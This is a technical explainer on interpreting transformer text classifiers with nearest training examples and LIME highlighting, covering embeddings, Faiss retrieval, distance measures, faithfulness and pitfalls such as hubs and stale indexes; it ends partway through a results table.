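# Explaining transformer classifier decisions with nearest training examples and LIME word highlighting

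## What a transformer classifier computes and what the two explanations claim about it

A text classifier assigns a piece of writing to one of a fixed set of classes, such as spam and not spam. Many classifiers are now built on transformers, neural networks that represent each word as a long list of numbers and combine these lists over many layers. Even a modest transformer has about a hundred million learned numbers, and nobody can tell from them why the model made a decision. People who have to justify or debug a prediction therefore generate an explanation afterwards. An example-based explanation shows a few training examples that the model represents similarly to the input. Word highlighting marks each word of the input with its estimated effect on the prediction. It is usually done with LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which deletes words at random and fits a simple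 model to the resulting changes in output.

Such classifiers are still useful now that large chat models exist. *Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer* (Warner, Chaffin and colleagues, 2024) found that small transformers built only for reading text still offer a very good tradeoff between performance and size. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (Roitman, 2026) puts their time per decision at 5 to 50 milliseconds, while a large language model typically takes half a second to five seconds.

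### A task to work with

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one sentence, the premise, entails another, the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither, which is labeled "neutral". Much of the work on explanations uses the Stanford Natural Language Inference (SNLI) corpus, which Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) introduced in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*. They showed crowd workers the caption of a photograph, without the photograph, and asked them to write three new captions, one definitely true, one that might be true, and one definitely false. For a caption about two dogs running through a field, the instructions gave the examples "There are animals outdoors", "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" and "The pets are sitting on a couch".

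About 2,500 workers produced 570,152 pairs in this way, of which 550,152 form the training set. Bowman and colleagues then had four more people label each pair in roughly a tenth of the corpus. At least three of the five labels agreed for 98% of those pairs, but all five agreed for only 58%. So if a retrieved training example's label looks odd, it may be one that people would disagree about.

In one example pair from the development set, the premise is "A man inspects the uniform of a figure in some East Asian country", and the hypothesis is "The man is sleeping". All five annotators chose contradiction.

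### From words to probabilities

BERT (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) is the standard example. Its tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a vocabulary of 30,000. It puts a classification token, CLS, at the front and a separator between the premise and the hypothesis, so that both sentences enter the network as a single sequence. Each token starts as the sum of three learned vectors, which represent the token itself, its position and the sentence it belongs to. In the smaller version of BERT, each vector has 768 numbers.

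The sequence then passes through 12 layers. In every layer each token's vector yields three further vectors, a query, a key and a value. The layer compares every query with every key, turns the comparisons into weights, and gives each token a weighted average of the values:

softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Here Q, K and V contain the queries, keys and values, and d is the length of a key. A small feed-forward network then transforms each token's vector separately. Since every token can draw on every other, the vector for "sleeping" soon includes some information from "inspects". The CLS token's vector also takes in information from the other tokens, and because CLS has no meaning of its own, its vector can hold whatever helps with the classification.

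The last layer's output for the CLS token is the final-layer embedding, a single vector h that represents the whole text. Some systems instead use an average over all tokens, as Su, Li and Lease (2023) do in *Wrapper Boxes*. Rajani, Krause and colleagues (2020) tried averages and maxima over tokens in *Explaining and Improving Model Behavior with k Nearest Neighbor Representations*, but got their best results from the CLS vector. Roitman, however, cites evidence that the CLS vector leaves out useful information held in other tokens and earlier layers. One reason to prefer the vector the classifier uses to make its decision is that anything in the text that affects the decision has to pass through it. An average over the other tokens may contain a lot of information that never reaches the output.

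The last part, the classification head, is small. It multiplies the embedding by a matrix of weights and adds a constant for each class:

z = Wh + b

With three classes and 768 dimensions, W has 2,304 entries. The three resulting scores can take any value, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

pⱼ = exp(zⱼ) / Σₖ exp(zₖ)

If the scores for the sleeping man were 2.0 for contradiction, 0.5 for neutral and −1.0 for entailment, the probabilities would be 0.786, 0.175 and 0.039, and the classifier would output contradiction.

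BERT learns general knowledge of language by filling in hidden words in a large body of text. Fine-tuning then adds the head and adjusts all the weights on the task's labelled examples. Devlin and colleagues warn that the CLS vector is not a meaningful representation of a sentence before fine-tuning. Looking up neighbours with an untuned BERT therefore uses a different model from the one that made the decision.

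### Where the explanations come from

Explaining a neural network by similar cases is an older idea than the transformer. For *How Case-Based Reasoning Explains Neural Networks*, Keane and Kenny (2019) went through 1,102 search results and dated the first true systems of this kind to 1999, when a Korean group and Rich Caruana and colleagues in the United States proposed them in parallel. Caruana's group used the activations inside a small network as features for finding the most similar training case. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME. *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2018) searched for neighbours at every layer of a deep network and used their labels to judge how well the training data supported a prediction. *Interpreting Neural Networks With Nearest Neighbors* (Wallace, Feng and Boyd-Graber, 2018) applied the method to text,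 including SNLI, and scored each word by how much removing it reduced the neighbours' agreement with the prediction. In 2020, Rajani and colleagues combined the two explanations on BERT and its successor RoBERTa. They looked for suspicious patterns in the neighbours of misclassified inputs and checked those patterns with LIME.

### What a nearest neighbour shows

Rajani and colleagues describe their neighbours as the training examples "responsible for" a prediction, but a search for close vectors cannot establish responsibility. Suppose the training pair nearest to the sleeping-man example has a premise about a woman jogging in a park, the hypothesis "The woman is sleeping", and the label contradiction. Someone who sees this pair beside the prediction could interpret it in three ways.

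The most modest is that the two pairs are similar in the model's representation. This is simply what the search measured, so it holds of every neighbour, relative to the chosen distance. It also has a consequence for the output. If the head is linear and wⱼ is its row of weights for class j, then for two embeddings h and h′

|zⱼ(h) − zⱼ(h′)| ≤ ‖wⱼ‖ · ‖h − h′‖

so texts with sufficiently close embeddings must get close scores. "Sufficiently" matters here, since every input has a nearest neighbour, and that of a strange input may be far away. Nor does closeness reveal what the two pairs have in common. It might be the clash between an activity and sleep, or just the word "sleeping".

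An ordinary classifier does not use the jogging woman, or any other training example, when it computes a decision. Papernot and McDaniel write out the computation as a chain of layers, each applied to the output of the one before. The computation uses only the input and the weights, so deleting the training set after training would not change any prediction. Some classifiers do decide by neighbours. Su and colleagues build them on top of neural embeddings, and they state that the examples then explain the new classifier and "*not* the original neural model".

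The remaining possibility is that the pair with the jogging woman is responsible for the decision through training, meaning that if it had been missing or labeled differently, the weights and the prediction would have been different. This can be true, because the training examples shaped the weights, but closeness does not prove it. If hundreds of other training pairs also combine an activity with sleep, removing this one may change nothing, while a pair far away in the embedding space may have changed the weights considerably. Testing this requires removing examples and retraining, or estimating the effect of doing so. Influence functions estimate this effect from the model's gradients, though Su and colleagues count them as after-the-fact approximations too.

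These claims are easy to confuse because people naturally use the word "because" for all of them. Keane and Kenny give the example of a network that predicts house prices, where the explanation is that it predicted this price because very similar houses had prices close to it. They also report an older distinction between explaining how a system reached its answer and explaining why the answer is a good one. The known prices of similar houses are decent evidence that the estimate is reasonable, but much weaker evidence of how the network arrived at it.

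### What a highlighted word shows

A LIME highlight describes how a word in the input affects the classifier's output. The weight on "sleeping" means that, across copies of this text with words left out, the presence of "sleeping" raises the probability of contradiction by roughly the amount shown. A negative weight means that the word lowers it. Ribeiro and colleagues claim only local fidelity, meaning that the explanation agrees with the classifier near one input, so a word that matters here may be irrelevant elsewhere. LIME treats the classifier as a black box, so its weights describe how the output responds to deletions but not what happens inside the layers.

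Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, describe such heat maps as claims about which parts of the input are more relevant than others, and point out that these claims assume each part contributes independently. This assumption is doubtful in NLI, because a contradiction is a relation between two sentences. For example, a classifier might give contradiction a probability of 0.9 when "inspects" and "sleeping" are both present, and 0.3 otherwise. A linear model fitted evenly to the four possible cases gives each word a weight of 0.3. Yet deleting either word from the full text lowers the probability by 0.6, and adding either word to a text that lacks the other leaves it unchanged. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, makes the same complaint about single-word scores and discusses methods that score pairs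 of words or phrases instead.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish two qualities that authors had often conflated. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the model's prediction. An explanation can have either without the other, as examples from SNLI illustrate.

The people who wrote the hypotheses tended to use certain words for certain labels. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) found that negations such as "nobody" are associated with contradiction. So is "sleeping", presumably because sleep contradicts almost any activity that a photograph shows. *e-SNLI* (2018), which extends the corpus with written explanations, adds that "friends" and "old" are typical of neutral hypotheses. A pattern like this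 is a shortcut, meaning that it correlates with the label in the training data without being a valid reason for it. Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone, and it got 67% of the SNLI test set right, about twice the accuracy of always guessing the most common label. Transformers can also predict labels from the hypothesis alone. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025), a small transformer reached 89.4% with both sentences and 61.6% with only the hypothesis.

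These figures show that the shortcut is available, but not that a model given both sentences takes it. Gururangan and colleagues also have some evidence on whether such models do. The best of three full models they tested scored 93.4% on the pairs that the hypothesis-only classifier got right and 72.7% on the others, although part of that gap may be because the second group is harder.

A classifier could ignore the premise, learn that "sleeping" means contradiction, and still label the sleeping man example correctly. An explanation that highlights both "inspects" and "sleeping" would seem plausible to nearly anyone, because a person would justify the answer the same way. But it would be unfaithful, because the classifier doesn't use "inspects", and it would hide the defect that someone checking the model would want to find.

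Conversely, highlights that look wrong can be useful. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to explain a classifier that separated newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity with 94% accuracy. LIME highlighted words like "Posting" and "Host", which are absurd as reasons. But "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class, so the highlights very probably reflected what the classifier was doing.

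Asking people whether an explanation looks right therefore cannot test its faithfulness, because, as Jacovi and Goldberg argue, people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. If users make better decisions with an explanation, that does not prove that the explanation is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though the highlights have nothing to do with the model's reasoning. Unfaithful explanations are most dangerous where the reasoning itself has consequences, as when a judge reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation to be the model's actual reasons.

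Strict faithfulness is probably impossible, because an explanation simpler than the model must lose some information. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore propose judging faithfulness by degree, asking whether a method is faithful enough for a given model and task, or for a given region of inputs. The degree is hard to measure because, as Sun notes, nobody can observe a model's decision process directly and every test must rely on a proxy. For neighbours, the right proxy depends on what one claims. Retraining without the jogging woman example is relevant to whether it shaped the decision, but not to the narrower claim that the two pairs have similar embeddings.

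## Retrieving the nearest training examples

Retrieval takes little besides the fine-tuned classifier, its training data and a search library. In the method of Rajani and colleagues, someone builds an index of the training examples once and then searches it for every input that needs an explanation:

1. Run each training text through the fine-tuned classifier and save one vector hᵢ, with the text and its label. Dropout, the random switching-off of units during training, must be off, or the same text gets a different vector each time.
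2. Compute the mean μ and standard deviation σ of every dimension over the training set, and standardise: h̃ᵢ = (hᵢ − μ) / (σ + ε), where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero.
3. Put the standardised vectors into an index, a data structure for finding close vectors.
4. Run the new input through the same classifier, and standardise its vector with the same μ and σ to get h̃′.
5. Find the k training vectors with the smallest squared distances dᵢ = ‖h̃′ − h̃ᵢ‖², and show their texts, labels and distances.

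Building the index takes less computation than one more round of training, since the texts only go forward through the network. Rajani and colleagues use Faiss, a search library developed mainly at Meta. Its simplest index takes 4 bytes per number, so 768-number vectors for all 550,152 SNLI training pairs need about 1.7 gigabytes. *An Empirical Comparison of Instance Attribution Methods for NLP* (Pezeshkpour, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) reports that the search took less than 0.0001 seconds per input with a BERT sentiment classifier, compared with about five minutes for influence functions over the top five layers.

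The simplest index compares the input with every stored vector, so its results are exact. *The Faiss library* (2024) notes that this becomes too slow for large datasets, and that the exact shortcuts available in low dimensions bring no speedup in high ones. Faiss therefore also offers approximate indexes, and its documentation gives the example of a method that is ten times faster but wrong 10% of the time. That error rate is acceptable for recommending similar products, but it would make one in ten explanations present the wrong pair as the nearest training example. Exact search is fast enough for half a million examples, so an approximate index is unnecessary at that size.

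Standardising can change which examples are nearest. Suppose one dimension has a standard deviation of 5 and another of 0.5. If two texts differ by one standard deviation in each, the first adds 25 to their squared distance and the second adds 0.25. After standardising, each adds 1. Transformers do have dimensions this uneven in scale. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, found that one to five dimensions dominate the usual similarity measures in the later layers of BERT, RoBERTa and two other models. When they removed one dimension from BERT's final layer, the similarities computed from the other 767 explained only 21% of the variance in the original similarities. The dominant dimensions correlated strongly with word position and punctuation.

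But Timkey and van Schijndel studied models before fine-tuning, and they looked at vectors for single tokens. Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff (2023), in *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge*, fine-tuned eight models on two-class tasks and found that the large dimensions survive and sometimes carry the information that separates the classes. When the task was to decide whether a sentence answers a question, a threshold on BERT's fifth-largest dimension came within 0.56% of the full classifier's accuracy, although a threshold on the largest dimension fell short by more than 22%. Standardising shrinks a dimension like this to the size of hundreds of others that the head may barely use. Standardising is a sensible default, but the neighbours retrieved with and without it are worth comparing for a few dozen inputs.

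### Which layer and which vector

Rajani and colleagues chose the last layer's CLS vector because it gave the largest gains when neighbours helped with the classification. They give no figures for the alternatives, and the best vector for classification may not be the best for explaining the classifier's decisions.

The available figures come mostly from images. In *Obtaining Example-Based Explanations from Deep Neural Networks*, Dong, Boström and colleagues (2025) tested their method, EBE-DNN, on ResNet18, an image network with 20 convolutional layers. They trained ResNet18 on three datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing), with 60,000 training images each, and CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles), with 50,000. At each layer, they used cosine similarity to find the training images nearest to each of 10,000 test images, then predicted the test image's class by a vote among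 these neighbours. The choice of layer affected accuracy far more than the number of neighbours did. On CIFAR-10, the vote was as accurate as the network at layers 16 and 19 but much less accurate at layer 15, where the neighbours came from several wrong classes. On MNIST, the vote was more accurate than the network at every layer but one. The middle layers gave the best results on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the two easier datasets.

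Yadav and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Behavior of k-NN as an Instance-Based Explanation Method*, reached a different conclusion. They took 1,000 test images per dataset and counted how often the single nearest neighbour had the label that the network predicted. This share rose from 0.328 at the first layer to 0.881 at the last on CIFAR-10, and from 0.962 to 0.998 on MNIST. The two studies used different networks and different measures. Dong and colleagues compared the vote with the true labels, while Yadav and Chaudhuri compared the neighbour's label with the network's prediction, even when that prediction was wrong. The second comparison is the relevant one for explanation. If a middle layer's neighbours classify better than the network, they must disagree with it on some of the inputs it gets wrong, and people often want those inputs explained.

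Late layers also have a drawback, because by then the network may have discarded details that do not help to tell the classes apart. For a test image of a blue car, Dong and colleagues found that the early layers retrieved images with similar colours, the middle layers retrieved cars with a similar hood and headlights, and the deepest layers retrieved some vehicles that looked quite unlike the input. In the extreme case, a classifier would map every contradiction to almost the same point, and the order of the neighbours would depend on tiny differences. A reader would then learn little more than that the model treats the sleeping man as a typical contradiction.

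Something similar happens in language models. In *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) fine-tuned models to generate text and inspected neighbours under several representations, including the final-layer vector of the last token. Some neighbourhoods mixed refusals of unsafe requests with statements about the date at which the model's knowledge ends. These texts share no topic, but they call for a similar kind of answer. Neighbours that look unrelated therefore don't necessarily mean that the index is broken.

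Anyone can compare layers on their own data. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) did this for a language model, using 48,496 vectors from training documents in eight groups. It predicted each vector's group by majority vote among its ten nearest neighbours, and chose layer 24 because the predictions were right 67% of the time there and 63% at layer 16. For a classifier, the better target is the class the model itself predicts. If two layers score about equally, the earlier one will probably give neighbours that more visibly resemble the input.

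Even after someone has chosen the last layer, "the final-layer vector" can mean two things. The formula z = Wh + b describes a head with a single linear step. Many real heads have another layer before it:

u = tanh(Vh + c), z = Wu + b

In this formula, V is another matrix of learned weights, c is a vector of constants, and tanh is a function that maps every number into the range from −1 to 1. The code quoted in the forum thread *Trying to understand XForSequenceClassification heads* shows this layer inside RoBERTa's classification head. The layer is easier to overlook in BERT, where the head looks purely linear but receives the "pooled output". Hugging Face, the company behind the most widely used transformer library, documents this output as the first token's vector after a linear layer and a tanh. Because h and u both have 768 numbers, a programmer can easily save the wrong one without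 noticing. The RoBERTa classifier in that thread also ignores the pooled output of the underlying model, so an index built from that output would contain vectors that the classifier doesn't use to make its decision.

The two vectors can have different neighbours because tanh flattens large values. If two texts have the values 2 and 4 in some dimension before the tanh, they have 0.964 and 0.999 after it, so the gap shrinks from 2 to 0.035. Since only a linear step follows u, closeness in u directly limits the difference in scores. Closeness in h also limits it, but more loosely, because V may stretch some differences. An index of u therefore suits the claim that the head treats two texts alike, while an index of h keeps distinctions that the head later removes. The explanation should include which vector was indexed.

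The vectors must come from the classifier being explained. According to *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), retrieval is meaningful only if the similarity reflects the model's own representation, which it does if the same encoder feeds the prediction. Using a general-purpose embedding model can hide the cause of an error, even though its neighbours often read better. Pezeshkpour and colleagues tested this on NLI pairs that a fine-tuned BERT had wrongly labelled as entailment because the two sentences shared many words. The rate of such overlap was 0.56 among the nearest neighbours by BERT's own embeddings, against 0.40 in a random selection. With embeddings from Sentence-BERT, a model for comparing sentences that they had not tuned on the task, the rate was 0.38 or 0.39, so those neighbours did not reveal the cause.

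### How many neighbours, and with which labels

The number of neighbours that vote can differ from the number shown to the reader. Rajani and colleagues used validation data to set the number of voting neighbours. They chose 16 for two small training sets based on SNLI and 64 for a set of 162,865 NLI pairs that people had written to fool earlier models, but they print only four neighbours for each example. Dong and colleagues recommend ten as a compromise between accuracy and readability, which makes more sense for small pictures than for pairs of sentences. Most people will read only about four or five texts with care. If more neighbours vote, the display can add a label count, such as "13 of 16 contradiction".

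The top few may also repeat one another. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models*, studied this for sets of 1, 5, 10 and 25 examples. They scored each set by how well its examples' gradients, combined, could reproduce the gradient of the input. By this measure the usual ways of choosing, such as taking the highest-ranked examples, often did worse than choosing at random. Their alternative starts from the 100 highest-ranked examples and picks a set S that covers them well, by looking for a large value of

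F(S) = Σᵢ maxⱼ∈S sim(i, j)

Each of the 100 candidates i adds to the total its similarity to the most similar chosen example j. A near-copy of an example already in the set adds almost nothing, so the method favors one that represents a different group. Another setting controls how much the original ranking counts. Schoenegger and Roth ranked examples by estimated influence, but the same selection method works with embedding distances. The reader then sees four examples that represent the nearest hundred instead of the four nearest, so the caption has to change too.

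Some systems show only neighbours whose label matches the prediction, which is easy to do because Faiss can skip any subset of the stored vectors. However, this filter makes every prediction look well supported. About a third of the SNLI training pairs are contradictions, so if the classifier wrongly outputs contradiction, the filter will still find four pairs that seem to support it. Without the filter, disagreement among the neighbours can serve as a warning. Such disagreement is common enough to be worth showing. Yadav and Chaudhuri's CIFAR-10 figure means that, even at the last layer, about one nearest neighbour in eight had a label other than the network's prediction.

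If users need to see supporting cases, it is fairer to show the nearest examples with the predicted label beside the nearest ones with any other label, along with their distances. For example, a contradiction example at squared distance 300 gives little support to a prediction of contradiction if there is an entailment example at 290.

Storing the classifier's prediction for each training example next to the human label also helps, because classifiers misclassify some of their training data. If an extremely close neighbour of the sleeping man is labelled neutral, the classifier very likely predicts contradiction for that neighbour as well, since close embeddings produce close scores. The neutral label then reflects a disagreement between the classifier and the annotators, and isn't evidence that the classifier is uncertain between two classes.

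### From distances to weights and a vote

A plain list treats the first neighbour and the tenth as equals. Rajani and colleagues instead give each of the k neighbours a weight that falls with its squared distance:

wᵢ = exp(−dᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(−dⱼ / T)

The sum runs over the k neighbours, so the weights add up to 1, and all other training examples get zero. The temperature T sets how steeply the weight falls. To get the vote for a class, one adds up the weights of the neighbours with that label:

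p(y) = Σ wᵢ over all neighbours i with label y

The distances go into the formula as they are, because Faiss returns squared distances, as Faiss' *MetricType and distances* explains. For three neighbours the result might look like this:

| Squared distance | Label | Weight at T = 1 | Weight at T = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | contradiction | 0.71 | 0.44 |
| 2 | contradiction | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| 4 | entailment | 0.04 | 0.21 |

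At T = 1 the three exponentials are 0.368, 0.135 and 0.018, and dividing each by their sum, 0.522, gives the weights. Contradiction wins the vote at both temperatures, but entailment's share is under 4% at T = 1 and 21% at T = 4. The same three neighbours can therefore look almost unanimous or divided, depending on the temperature, which the reader never sees.

Real distances are much larger than these. Each standardised dimension has a variance of 1, so the squared difference between two unrelated vectors averages 2 per dimension, or 1,536 over 768 dimensions. If the three nearest neighbours lie at distances of 400, 410 and 420, then with T = 1 the first gets more than 99.99% of the weight, and the vote effectively copies its label. With T = 10 the weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. For this reason, Rajani and colleagues choose T separately for each model, using validation data.

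The weights also don't show how far away the neighbours are. Adding the same amount to every distance multiplies all the exponentials by the same factor, which cancels when the weights are normalised. Neighbours at 101, 102 and 104 therefore get the same weights as in the table, even though the input may be unlike anything in the training set. A display that shows weights should also show the raw distances, preferably with a reference point, such as the share of validation inputs whose nearest neighbour is farther away.

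The vote among the nearest training examples is a separate classifier that shares the transformer's embedding, and it can disagree with the classification head. Its accuracy as a classifier is a separate question from how well it explains the head's decisions.

### Neighbours that mislead

Some training examples are retrieved for a great many inputs. *Hubness Reduction Improves Sentence-BERT Semantic Spaces* (2023) defines these hubs as points that are among the k nearest neighbours of many others even when k is small, and reports that they can be common in sentence embeddings. A hub is often not a near neighbour of the texts it is retrieved for in return, since if one text is among the ten nearest neighbours of a hundred others, at least ninety of those cannot be among its own ten. A user who saw the same pair beside the sleeping man and beside eighty unrelated inputs would learn more about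 the geometry of the embedding space than about any of the predictions.

To find hubs, one can retrieve neighbours for every training example and count how often each example appears. With k = 10 the average count is exactly 10, so an example that appears 500 times stands out. *Are we describing the same sound?* (2024), a study of embeddings of words about piano playing, summarises such counts by their skewness and by the Robin Hood index, which is the share of places in the neighbour lists that would have to be reassigned for all items to appear equally often. The study treats a skewness above 1 or an index above 0.25 as significant. *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025) lists about a dozen methods for reducing hubs, but also questions whether hubs are always a problem. For an explanation, the least intrusive remedy is to keep the ranking and print the count,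 as in "this example is a neighbour of 500 others".

A training example retrieved for many inputs may be mislabelled. Schoenegger and Roth cite earlier findings that training items with high influence scores for many inputs tend to be outliers, mislabelled, or poorly fitted by the model. Pezeshkpour and colleagues found more variety among embedding neighbours than among the top examples of gradient-based methods, so this problem seems less common with embedding neighbours. Still, Rajani and colleagues retrieved mislabelled pairs, as well as ambiguous ones such as a premise about a man at a stand full of drinks and lemons, with the hypothesis "The man is selling food" and the label contradiction. It is better to keep such pairs in the index and mark them as doubtful. Deleting them would make the explanations tidier but less accurate, because the classifier trained on them with those labels.

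Near-duplicates waste space in a short list of retrieved examples. SNLI contains them by design, since workers wrote three hypotheses for each caption. One of Rajani and colleagues' training sets has 8,330 pairs, of which 1,666 are originals and the rest are minimal edits meant to flip the label. For example, two pairs share a hypothesis, but in one premise a man rides a motorcycle with a small child and in the other he drives a blue truck with the child. A search near either pair is likely to return others from the same source. Grouping pairs by source and showing one per group leaves room for different examples. If pairs in a group have different labels, though, the contrast is informative and should stay visible.

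An outdated index is harder to notice because it still returns plausible examples. Rajani and colleagues retrieved neighbours for one input, about a man jumping into the air, from two versions of BERT. The version trained on the original pairs wrongly predicted contradiction, and its four printed neighbours were all contradictions. The version also trained on the edited pairs correctly predicted entailment, and its four printed neighbours were all entailments. Anyone who had updated the classifier but kept the old retrieval system would have shown four contradictions to explain a prediction of entailment. Comparing an input vector from the new version with stored vectors from the old one is even worse, because training can give a dimension a different role in each version, which leaves the distance between the vectors with no clear meaning.

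Every retrained model therefore needs a new index, with new values of μ and σ. If an identifier of the model's weights is saved with the index, the system can block searches when it doesn't match the loaded model. A quick test is to run a hundred training texts through the live system as if they were new inputs and check that each one retrieves itself, or an exact copy, at a distance of almost zero. This catches a wrong model version, a forgotten standardisation step, active dropout and differences in tokenisation.

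Nearest-example explanations show users the training data itself, so changing the search settings cannot solve the problem of private data. If a hospital trains a classifier on patients' messages, anyone who requests an explanation for one message sees messages from other patients. A user who can submit any number of inputs can collect the training set a few texts at a time, since a thousand queries with four neighbours each reveal up to 4,000 texts. The hospital could limit retrieval to staff who may already read the messages, or search only messages from patients who have consented. Under the second option, it can no longer describe the results as the nearest training examples, because the true nearest one may have been excluded. Replacing names and dates in the displayed text gives patients some protection, but it can remove the words that made the two texts similar. When someone asks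 the hospital to delete their data, it has to delete the entry in the index as well as the original message.

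## Choosing the distance between embeddings

Rajani and colleagues rank training examples by squared Euclidean distance. Other measures are just as easy to compute and often rank different examples highest. In the formulas below, h is the input's embedding and hᵢ is the embedding of a training example.

Euclidean distance is the length of the straight line between the two points, where m runs over the dimensions:

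‖h − hᵢ‖ = √Σₘ (hₘ − hᵢₘ)²

Cosine similarity depends only on the angle between the two vectors and ignores their lengths:

cos(h, hᵢ) = h·hᵢ / (‖h‖ ‖hᵢ‖)

Cosine similarity equals 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The dot product h·hᵢ is the sum of the products of matching coordinates, and it equals the cosine times both vectors' lengths. For both measures, larger values mean closer examples.

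Gradient cosine compares how training on each of two texts would change the model's weights. The loss is the error that training is meant to reduce, and its gradient for a text lists how the loss would change if each weight rose slightly. The measure is cos(g, gᵢ), where g is the gradient for the new input and gᵢ is the gradient for training example i. A high value means that a training step on one text would move the weights in nearly the same direction as a step on the other. Computing a gradient requires a label, and a new input has none, so its gradient uses the predicted class.

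The first three measures are closely related:

‖h − hᵢ‖² = (‖h‖ − ‖hᵢ‖)² + 2‖h‖‖hᵢ‖(1 − cos(h, hᵢ))

If all embeddings have the same length, the first term vanishes and all three give the same order, so any disagreement between them comes from differences in length. *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) proves that for vectors of length 1, one minus the cosine is exactly half the squared Euclidean distance.

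Subtracting the mean embedding changes the cosine and the dot product, which depend on where the origin is, but not the Euclidean distance. For example, the vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98. After subtracting their mean, (10, 0), they point in opposite directions and have a cosine of −1, but their Euclidean distance is still 2.

### Most of the embedding does not affect the output

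A linear head computes the scores z = Wh + b. Adding the same number to every score leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, because the common factor cancels. The probabilities therefore depend only on differences between scores. With C classes there are C − 1 independent differences, which one gets by subtracting the last score from each of the others:

zⱼ − z_C = (wⱼ − w_C)·h + bⱼ − b_C

Each difference depends on h only through the component of h along wⱼ − w_C. These vectors span at most C − 1 dimensions, and moving h at right angles to all of them changes none of the probabilities.

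For NLI, at most 2 of the embedding's 768 directions affect the classifier's output. If two embeddings differed equally in every direction, these 2 directions would contribute 0.26% of the squared distance. Fine-tuning spreads the classes out along these directions, so their actual share is larger, but Euclidean distance still weights all directions equally. Two texts can therefore be far apart and have identical predicted probabilities, or be fairly close and fall on opposite sides of a decision boundary.

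The argument applies to the vector that enters the final linear step, which is u rather than h if the head has a tanh layer. Small changes to h still affect the probabilities along at most C − 1 directions, but those directions depend on h.

One option is to measure distance only along the head's directions. The simplest way is to subtract the mean of each text's C scores from each of those scores, then compute the Euclidean distance between the two resulting lists. This distance depends only on differences that affect the output, and it is zero exactly when the two texts get the same probabilities.

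However, this measure discards nearly everything that makes an example informative. The nearest example to the sleeping man would be whichever training pair has the most similar probabilities. It might be about a woman asleep or about nobody being in a boat, so the reader would learn little beyond the probabilities themselves. The other 766 directions may distinguish a clash between an activity and sleep from a simple negation, even if the head does not. A reasonable compromise is to retrieve the nearest hundred examples with the full embedding and then mark those whose probabilities differ clearly from the input's.

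### A worked example

Suppose that embeddings have two dimensions, that there are two classes, and that the difference between the two scores equals the first coordinate. The second coordinate then has no effect on the output. The input is (1, 0), which gets a probability of 0.73 for class 1, and there are four training examples to choose from:

| Example | Euclidean distance | Cosine | Dot product | Distance along the head's direction | Probability of class 1 |
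|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = (1, 3) | 3.00 | 0.316 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.73 |
| B = (−0.2, 0) | 1.20 | −1 | −0.2 | 1.2 | 0.45 |
| C = (3, 0.3) | 2.02 | 0.995 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 0.95 |
| D = (6, 6) | 7.81 | 0.707 | 6.0 | 5.0 | 0.998 |

Each measure ranks a different example first. B is nearest by Euclidean distance, but it lies across the decision boundary, so the model assigns it to the other class. C is nearest by cosine and points almost the same way as the input, but it gets a much more confident prediction. D has the largest dot product because it is long, although it is the farthest away by Euclidean distance. A is nearest along the head's direction and gets exactly the same output, but it differs from the input in the coordinate that the head ignores.

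For the same classifier and input, a person who saw only B might conclude that the prediction was doubtful, while someone shown D would see a clear case of class 1.

### Three tests of the measures

In *Evaluation of Similarity-Based Explanations*, Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020) compared fourteen measures using three tests. Nine of the measures applied Euclidean distance, cosine or dot product to the raw input, the last hidden layer or all hidden layers joined. The other five used gradients and included gradient cosine and influence functions.

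The model randomization test ranks the training examples twice for each input, once with the trained network and once with a copy whose weights are random. If the two rankings are nearly the same, the measure hardly depends on what the model learned. A rank correlation near zero is the desired result.

The identical class test checks whether the top-ranked training example has the class that the model predicted for the input. The identical subclass test is stricter. Hanawa and colleagues randomly merged each dataset's original classes into two large ones, trained the model on the merged labels, and checked whether the top-ranked example came from the same original class as the input. If cats and frogs are both labeled "animal", for example, the top-ranked example for a cat should be another cat. This test used only correctly classified inputs.

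The researchers ran the tests on two image datasets (MNIST and CIFAR-10), two text datasets (TREC, with questions in six types, and AGNews, with news items in four categories) and two tables of numerical features (Vehicle and Segment). They used logistic regression on all six, small convolutional networks on the images, a small feed-forward network on the tables and a Bi-LSTM on the texts. A Bi-LSTM is an older kind of network that processes a sentence word by word in both directions. They also used MobileNetV2, a larger image network, on CIFAR-10. For each combination of dataset and model, they trained on part of the data, drew 500 test inputs, and repeated the procedure ten times.

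The average success rates for the four measures were:

| Measure | Identical class | Identical subclass |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean, last layer | 0.880 | 0.631 |
| Cosine, last layer | 0.888 | 0.636 |
| Dot product, last layer | 0.579 | 0.284 |
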